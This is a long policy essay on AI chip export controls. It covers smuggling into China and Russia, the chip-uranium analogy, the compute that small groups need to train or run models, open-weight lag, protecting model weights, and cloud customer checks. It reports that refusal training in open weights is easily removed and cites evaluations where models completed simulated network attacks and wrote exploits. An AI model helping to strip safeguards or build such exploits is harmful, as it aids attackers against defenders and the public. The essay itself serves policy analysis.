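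Unlike the parts in a cruise missile, AI chips are few, expensive and hard to run without the manufacturer's help. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it gives no service or support to diverted systems. Russia also remains short of AI chips. *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (Charter 97, 2026), a translation of a Reuters report, describes Russian supercomputers running on outdated processors. This could be taken as evidence that a ban on AI chips works even though ordinary chips still get through.

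I would be wary of that inference for a reason that concerns China.

China is short of AI chips too, so smugglers can easily sell an H100 in Shenzhen, and Russians have to outbid Chinese companies for it. An exemption would end that shortage, leaving Russians with less competition. The servers that went through India in 2024 suggest that Russian buyers can pay when someone has stock to sell.

### Chips reaching China now

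The controls leak on a much larger scale when they target China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

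Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing or been diverted:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows how much smuggling comes to light, so Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% does, with a median of 25%. At 25%, each confirmed chip implies four smuggled chips. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

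The second starts with the market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For this estimate, Epoch AI drew on reporters' contacts with Chinese dealers and assumed that a typical dealer might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median was about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

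Nearly nine-tenths of the estimate, about 250,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, comes from two cases on which no court has ruled. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other involves chips imported by Megaspeed. The evidence in the second case is that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

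Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI modelled its second method largely on CNAS's work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, identified 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total.

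Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025. In Florida, prosecutors said a group had shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and that investigators had stopped two further shipments. Three other people are accused of trying to buy hundreds of servers for Chinese customers. Gerut reports that a company's own compliance checks stopped their first order, worth $170 million.

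BIS also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but most of it came from cases against Applied Materials and Cadence over chipmaking equipment and design technology. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told Gerut that "the top priority for enforcement is anything with a China nexus."

Rybicki's remark suggests an argument for exempting China. If BIS no longer had to chase chips bound for Chinese companies, its investigators could spend their time on Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose combined demand is far smaller. Legal sales would also undercut the smugglers who now supply China. But BIS would be watching for a few thousand chips leaving China while the country lawfully imported hundreds of thousands, and it would have no right to inspect the buyers.

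### Moving the trade, and the cost to countries in between

Controls on one transit country may push chip smuggling into another. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) compares this to whack-a-mole. Washington restricted chip sales to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie predicted that controls there would move it again, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia, or Latin America.

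BIS's choice of Brazil in November 2026 fits the prediction but does not prove it. Southeast Asia was also building data centres quickly, so more chips would have gone there anyway, and investigators tend to find smuggling where they look. The Russian figures suggest displacement is incomplete. When allied countries stopped selling to Russia, China and Hong Kong took over much of the trade, but Russia's total imports of the controlled goods still fell by more than half.

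The trade moves farther when buyers want the goods more. Chinese companies have enough money to make a new route worthwhile almost anywhere, which is why BIS keeps adding countries. Russian demand could sustain fewer routes, but if China were exempt, Russian buyers would need only one good route.

Intermediary countries bear much of the burden. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and that Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force in response. The Diplomat (2025) argued that Malaysia would probably have to extend its export control law to rented computing and place enforceable obligations on the companies that provide it. Malaysia would do this mainly to keep chips from companies it has no particular reason to fear.

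The Diffusion Rule's national caps caused resentment in Europe. Hmaidi and Chang observe in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that the rule divided the European Union, leaving 10 members without quotas and 17 with them. A cloud company with customers in Austria would have had a reason to build in Germany instead. According to Carnegie, India was likely to reach its cap quickly.

For allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, the harm is the loss of Chinese customers. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, describes worries in Tokyo that following Washington's lead would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Trump administration also made it hard for partners to plan by loosening chip controls while Congress was trying to tighten them.

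A policy aimed only at Iran, North Korea and Russia would spare these countries most of the expense. Many of them already restrict trade with all three, and few of their companies depend on that trade. The United States might therefore get their help more easily, which would partly make up for the loss of controls on China.

### China as a supplier

Even a perfect ban on American chips would fail if the countries it covered could buy Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

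The main constraint on Huawei's AI chip output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the chip. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese companies want to buy nearly all the AI chips Huawei can make. ByteDance has ordered $5.6 billion of one version of the Ascend 950, according to Tom's Hardware, and Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders. In May 2026 Sberbank's chief executive said he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but Reuters noted that the bank faced stiff competition for them from Chinese internet firms. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that systems with Chinese AI chips may reach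 the Russian market in 2027, though people in the industry don't yet expect them to replace Nvidia's on a large scale.

The United States has also tried to discourage foreign buyers. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Chinese AI chips, including certain Ascend models, risked breaking American export controls, and that penalties could include imprisonment. The warning rests on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. If a factory made an Ascend chip without a required licence, a company that later uses the chip may also be breaking the law. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to install Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the remarks.

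A threat of this kind works best on countries that can lawfully buy Nvidia chips. A Malaysian data centre that used Ascend chips could lose its supply of Nvidia ones. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no lawful supply to lose, so the threat does little to deter the states that a narrower policy would target.

Huawei's chip shortage is a good reason to doubt that China can soon supply the world. Hmaidi and Chang concluded in 2025 that other countries would have to follow American rules until someone else could offer high-end chips in quantity, and Huawei's output since then supports that conclusion. Huawei does not have enough spare chips to supply a large data centre programme in India or Brazil.

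Supplying a few hostile states, though, would take far fewer chips. One per cent of Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 8,800 H100-equivalents, roughly what Russia may have received through India in 2024. Beijing could direct that many chips to Moscow without much harm to ByteDance. It could also let Russian companies rent chips in Chinese data centres, which would not require any exports. Russia comes after other buyers because of Chinese commercial and political priorities, which Beijing can change.

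Exempting China from American controls would also leave more Huawei chips available for export. If ByteDance could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, it would need fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei would have a reason to look for customers abroad. Beijing might prevent this by continuing to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips, as it did in 2025 when it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. But then Beijing's industrial policy, rather than an American export rule, would be keeping Huawei's chips out of Russia.

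## Can limits on chips stop a small group at all?

A few thousand chips would be enough for a modest national AI programme in Russia. A terrorist group or criminal gang would struggle to house and power that many, and would rarely need them, because most of what it might want from AI takes little hardware. Limits on chips could therefore fail to stop such a group even if they were perfectly enforced.

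### The comparison with uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more hopeful about chip limits. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They expect superpowers to deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. They consider threats less dependable against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, so they argue that governments have to limit what these actors can do. Their main proposal for hardware is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

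Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, and few suppliers can do it. The amount also matters, since more fissile material can mean a bigger explosion and more computing power produces a more capable model. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its score on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count. Under their proposal, a seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and owners would report resales. Inspectors would check sites with the help of tamper-evident cameras, and the scrapping of obsolete chips would be verified. Updated firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could shut a chip down in the wrong country or block it from connecting to unapproved chips.

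In principle, none of this requires targeting China. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its own chips in the same way, since neither it nor the United States gains if terrorists obtain them. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure Soviet nuclear material. But their example of diversion is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China.

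The comparison between chips and fissile material is sound on manufacture but much weaker on quantity. A bomb needs a minimum mass of fissile material, so a group with one kilogram of highly enriched uranium cannot build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Chips have no such minimum, at least once a group has enough to hold the model in memory. Half as many chips can do the same calculation in roughly twice the time, so a shortage mostly slows the group down.

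Civilian use also makes chips harder to count. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses outside research reactors and medical isotope production, so an unfamiliar buyer will attract attention. But Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, mostly for ordinary commercial work, so an inspector who finds 30 of them in a warehouse learns very little about what they are for.

A nuclear weapon also uses up its uranium, whereas chips that train one model can train another a month later. More importantly, people can copy a finished model's weights, which they can't do with uranium. This is the largest weakness in the argument from correlation, because a group that downloads a model gets its capability without ever having owned the chips its developer used to train it.

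Substitutes for AI chips are also easier to find. A bomb maker without enriched uranium needs plutonium, which governments guard just as closely, while someone without H100s can use older chips, gaming cards or Chinese hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well a Huawei system suits the models that DeepSeek normally runs on Nvidia's H800s.

Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the same expert dialogue as Chan, says strict control of nuclear materials has helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. But Zheng doubts that material controls or limits on quantity can do the same for AI, because it is cheap to use, easy to replicate and already spread across civilian business.

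### What fits under the American threshold

The November 2026 rule on rented computing from BIS gives a convenient yardstick, because it sets a figure for how much is too much. Below 12,000,000 TPP, a data centre can serve a customer from an arms-embargoed country without triggering it. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

Dividing the threshold by the bit length alone gives the combined speed of those chips at 16-bit arithmetic, about 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they manage 40% of that. Over 90 days they would perform:

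7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison. It is an open-weight model from December 2024 that performed about as well as the leading closed models it was tested against, including GPT-4o. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually reckon on six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. So the training took about:

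6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The 758 chips would get about 70% of the way there in 90 days and finish in 127.

We can check this against DeepSeek's report that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. With 758 chips, that would take about 3,680 hours, or 153 days. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

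The same calculation works for other models. The training estimates here, except the DeepSeek-V3 figure, come from Epoch AI, which labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates as speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Operations to train | Time on 758 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
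| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 53 years |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The threshold would seriously hinder a company trying to match GPT-5 or Grok 4, which suits the rule's purpose, but it would hardly affect a small group. If the group has no headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country, the rule doesn't apply to it, however much computing power it rents.

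BIS could lower the threshold, but not far enough to stop a small group. A threshold a hundred times lower would equal about eight H100s, the number in a single server. If BIS also applied the rule to customers from every country, since terrorists can come from anywhere, its officials would be reviewing the computing bills of universities, hospitals and small software firms around the world.

### Training, adapting and running

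A small group would have little reason to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 when it could download that model for free. Training one would also take money, engineers and many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers of cutting-edge models as using tens of thousands of chips for months, and even DeepSeek-V3, a comparatively economical model, was trained on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

Adapting an existing model means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to improve it at some task or change how it responds. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training of V3. The later stage that turned it into a usable assistant took only 5,000 chip-hours, less than one five-hundredth as many, and cost about $10,000. An eight-chip server delivers 5,000 chip-hours in 26 days, although a model as large as V3 needs several servers to fit in memory. Smaller models need correspondingly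 less computing time and memory.

Developers have since put more effort into this later stage of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese company Z.ai as attributing every gain in its GLM-5.3 model to further training on the same base as its predecessor. Adaptation can achieve more than it used to, which weakens the case for chip limits, but a company scaling it up is probably using far more than 5,000 chip-hours, so a small group might not be able to repeat the result.

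Running a model takes the fewest chips, and the minimum usually depends on memory. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so at one byte each it needs nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and would need 35 of the same chips. Using newer chips with more memory or compressing the parameters would lower these numbers, and many smaller models run on a single gaming card. Smugglers move hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so officials enforcing export controls can't reliably detect quantities this small.

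| Activity | Rough scale | Could a chip limit stop a small group? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips for months | Yes, though few groups would try |
| Training a model some way behind it | Hundreds to a few thousand chips for months | Sometimes |
| Adapting an existing model | One to a few dozen chips for days or weeks | Hardly ever |
| Running an existing model | One to a few dozen chips | No |
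| Using a company's model through an account | None | No |

### Falling costs and the open-weight gap

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, the original GPT-4 scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scores 146 and took about a fifth as much computing to train. Kimi K2.5 comes within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computing. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right that computing predicts ability among models of the same period, but a fixed ceiling on chips allows more ability each year, so BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to keep the same limit on ability.

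Using models is getting cheaper too. An August 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task on cybersecurity tasks that it and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro always solved. V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 per task. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may partly reflect how hard each company is competing for customers.

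A small group can wait for a free model that matches what the best closed models can do now. Epoch AI put the average wait at four months for January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found the previous October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

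The gap seems to be a little longer on cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI found the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, similar to a closed model from February on cyber tasks and to one from December overall. Barry puts its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimates don't agree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but all of them are in months.

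In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its measurement of the earlier gap between closed and open-weight models could not show how soon open-weight developers would repeat those jumps.

### Scale, secrecy and time

Supporters of chip limits can answer that serious harm requires using a model on a large scale. This argument has some merit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports research suggesting that demand for running models is growing much faster than the supply of computing. A gang would have to outbid businesses for capacity.

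A small group wouldn't need to outbid other bidders for many chips, though. DeepSeek generates about 1,850 tokens a second on each H800. At that rate, a thousand copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second would need about 27 chips. A less skilled operator would get less from each chip, and the copies would also need computing power to read their inputs. But even at a tenth of DeepSeek's efficiency, they would need about 270 chips, around a third of BIS's threshold. Chip limits could seriously restrict computing on a larger scale, but that scale is more typical of a state, such as one that wants to analyse a whole population's messages every day.

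Another answer is that the most dangerous models are closed, so groups cannot run them on their own hardware. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this, since it placed Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot later released, significantly below the newest closed models. But a less capable model may still be dangerous. TechInformed reports that in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, after evaluators gave it initial access. The network was deliberately vulnerable and, according to AISI, had no active defenders. AISI thinks the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours.

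Once a downloadable model is good enough to help with a particular kind of harm, its distance from the frontier protects against that harm only by helping defenders who have better tools. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

The best argument for chip limits is that they give defenders time. Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation to give governments time to make society more resilient, and don't present it as a permanent solution to misuse. They combine chip controls with other defences because they expect each to fail in some cases. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best systems to find and repair weaknesses.

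Limits on a group's own chips add little to that period. Limits on the companies that train the models the group will download could lengthen it, and the leading companies are mostly Chinese. If Moonshot had fewer chips, its next open-weight model might come later or be less capable. So the controls on China may do more to delay terrorists' access to advanced AI than any control aimed at terrorists, even though that is not their main purpose. A policy that exempted China in order to target only small groups would therefore lose the controls that may affect those groups most.

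That effect may still be small. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of controls. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 84 days ahead of Ergo, an American open-weight model. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights and nothing else changed, small groups might lose about three months of progress in open models. They might lose more if American companies release open models partly to compete with Chinese ones.

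### Guarding the models

A small group could also get round a chip limit by stealing a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The thief would need enough hardware to run the model but not to train it, and could remove the developer's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies cannot realistically secure their weights against the most capable states without crippling themselves, partly because many of their researchers are foreign nationals. They propose a lower standard that would stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders. Companies could work towards it by restricting which employees can access the weights, watching for insider threats and submitting to government-mandated penetration tests.

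A few companies hold the most capable closed models and have commercial reasons to protect them, so preventing the theft of these models is more manageable than tracking millions of chips. It also needs no rule about China, although security that made the models much harder for terrorists to steal would probably make them somewhat harder for Chinese intelligence to steal too.

A small group doesn't need to steal a model's weights if the developer releases them publicly. Hendrycks and colleagues write that releasing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be "a far greater threat" than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are far more likely to use them for a biological attack. AISI notes that once the weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests often gives little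 protection, since people with the weights can easily undo it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing models above certain levels of danger, such as those with the skills of an expert virologist.

American policy has so far focused on closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the AI Diffusion Rule's now-rescinded controls on model weights covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That threshold is 17 times the estimated training compute for Kimi K2.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

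Restricting the release of open-weight models has real drawbacks, because these models let companies keep their data private and let outside researchers study how a model works. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that they also strengthen defence, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Banning only models that test above a set threshold for biological or cyber danger would preserve most of the benefits, if governments could agree on the tests.

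Washington could not impose such a ban on Moonshot or Z.ai through American law alone. It would need help from Beijing, which proposed its own export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Washington would be asking for that help while trying to keep chips from the same companies.

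## Can cloud customer checks find dangerous users without singling out Chinese ones?

A group that owns no chips can rent them from a cloud company, which gives the company a chance to identify the group. Such a check can work without a list of countries. The US government first planned one in January 2021 to find hackers. Since then, US cloud rules and bills have come to focus mainly on Chinese companies, and the most detailed customer check now in force is one that Chinese chip buyers must run on their own users.

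### How a check would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first full proposal for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on rented AI computing. The US government never adopted it, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but later rules and bills use many of the same parts.

The first step in the check is to estimate how many operations a customer has used. A cloud company can do this without looking at the customer's data because it bills by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. If that took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, and the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the threshold would be about 15 million hours on an H100, or some $30 million at $2 an hour. With warnings set at 50% and 80% of the threshold, a customer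 renting 5,000 H100s would trigger them after about 61 and 98 days and reach the threshold after 123. In practice the company would usually know sooner, because customers talk to a sales team before renting thousands of chips.

The company then establishes who the customer is by collecting registration papers, a tax number and a list of directors. It also asks for the name, birth date, nationality and identity number of everyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. It compares the answers with government registries, and asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it.

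After that, the company watches for changes, such as usage that suggests training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. It also compares the customer with the government's "high-risk" profiles. Some warning signs concern conduct, such as unexplained funding or a request for far more computing than leading models need, and others concern origin, such as directors who work with research institutes in a "country of concern". The company reports a match to the government, but other rules determine whether it must also refuse the customer. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a licence before anyone on the Entity List could rent computing above the threshold.

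They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. A ban would also push Chinese developers towards other suppliers. Under their scheme, most Chinese companies could still have rented American chips but would have faced more questions than other customers.

Egan and Heim designed the scheme for the training of frontier models, so it was never meant to catch small groups. They left out the running of finished models, though they acknowledged that less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. A thousand copies of DeepSeek's model, running on 27 chips for a year, would use about 237,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the threshold. A check that reached customers of that size would have to cover a great many ordinary accounts. Egan and Heim therefore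 suggested a light identity check for everyone and a full investigation only for the largest customers.

### From hackers to Chinese companies

The light check already had a legal basis. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order on "malicious cyber-enabled activities" that directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving on before investigators could trace them.

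The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The secretary of commerce could have restricted customers from particular countries. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* describes the proposal as the first under that order.

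Hacking was still the official reason for the reporting duty, which covered models that someone could use in cyberattacks. But the 2023 order identified those models by the amount of computation used to train them, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, and hackers do not train models that large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was below the threshold and Grok 4 was above it. Washington would mainly have learned from the reports which foreign companies were building frontier models on American machines, and most companies outside the United States that were trying to build such models were Chinese.

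The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, complained that the Commerce Department had not settled which services the proposed rule covered or what an adequate check would involve. It also argued that the rule did not account for how little customer information some companies could obtain. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order but left his own 2021 order in place. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to verify foreign customers, almost six years after a president first ordered one.

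BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so section 744.24 attaches its condition to the chips. A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let BIS regulate the rental directly. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, when the secretary of commerce decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill does not name a country or require KYC checks. But its definition extends to reckless and negligent access, which would probably give cloud companies a reason to check their customers even if BIS never required it.

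The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill the month before. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills for the year-end defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes them as restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It is not yet clear whether the Remote Access Security Act will be among them.

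Supporters of other measures are more open about targeting China. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports on the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said that adversaries, "especially China", should not be able to get round export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". His co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. When BIS issued section 744.24 in November, the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) presented it as a rule against Chinese AI firms "and other restricted entities".

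| Measure | Whom it is meant to find | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (January 2021) | Foreign hackers | In place, but without a final rule |
| Proposed Commerce rule (January 2024) | Foreign hackers and foreign developers of large models | Not finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House in January 2026) | Any foreign person whose use poses a serious risk | In the Senate |
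| H200 rule (January 2026) | Military and weapons users of chips sold to China | In force |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Foreign adversaries, "especially China" | Introduced |
| Section 744.24 (November 2026) | Large customers from embargoed countries | In force |

The change of purpose also changed the size of customer Washington was looking for. A hacker rents only a few servers, so finding hackers means checking small accounts, but finding companies that train frontier models requires checking only the largest customers.

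### Chinese buyers as suspects and inspectors

One rule does require checks for dangerous users of every size, but it applies to chips in China. Under this January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews sales there of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, though the MI325X's TPP is only just below the limit.

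Some of the conditions protect American customers. Besides the 50% cap on shipments, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American buyers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment, or a sample from it, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

The other conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that they are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also confirm that no such user, and nobody on the Entity List, will get remote access. Because the exporter cannot know this by itself, it must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS with the list of intended remote users, which covers customers from Belarus, China, Cuba,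 Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

If the buyer rents out the chips, two more conditions apply. It may not let a barred party use, even indirectly, a model trained on them. It also needs BIS's permission to transfer the weights of such a model to anyone the exporter has not disclosed. Read literally, this second condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on H200s, since publication gives the weights to everyone. BIS may have been thinking only of cloud customers, but the rule has no exception for open-weight models. If BIS enforced it literally, it would be one of the few American rules to affect the models that small groups can download.

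Suppose Alibaba's cloud division buys 10,000 H200s. BIS would then rely on Alibaba to keep the Chinese armed forces from using them, even though it restricts chip sales to China partly because it suspects civilian companies of sharing computing power with the armed forces. Alibaba has little to lose by refusing a criminal gang or a North Korean front company, and Beijing would be unlikely to object. Refusing a Chinese military institute would be harder, because it might be a valuable customer with powerful allies. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also forbids Chinese organisations to help carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, so Alibaba could break Chinese law by turning the institute away to meet the American condition. A Russian bank would probably be harder to refuse than the gang but easier than the institute.

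Delegated checks are therefore likely to work best against users whom both Washington and Beijing fear, and worst against the Chinese military users who worry Washington most. BIS reserves the right to verify exporters' statements by any method it considers appropriate, but its officials need Beijing's consent to inspect a data centre in China.

### Few chips have moved

Washington approved the sales readily. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, were cleared to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

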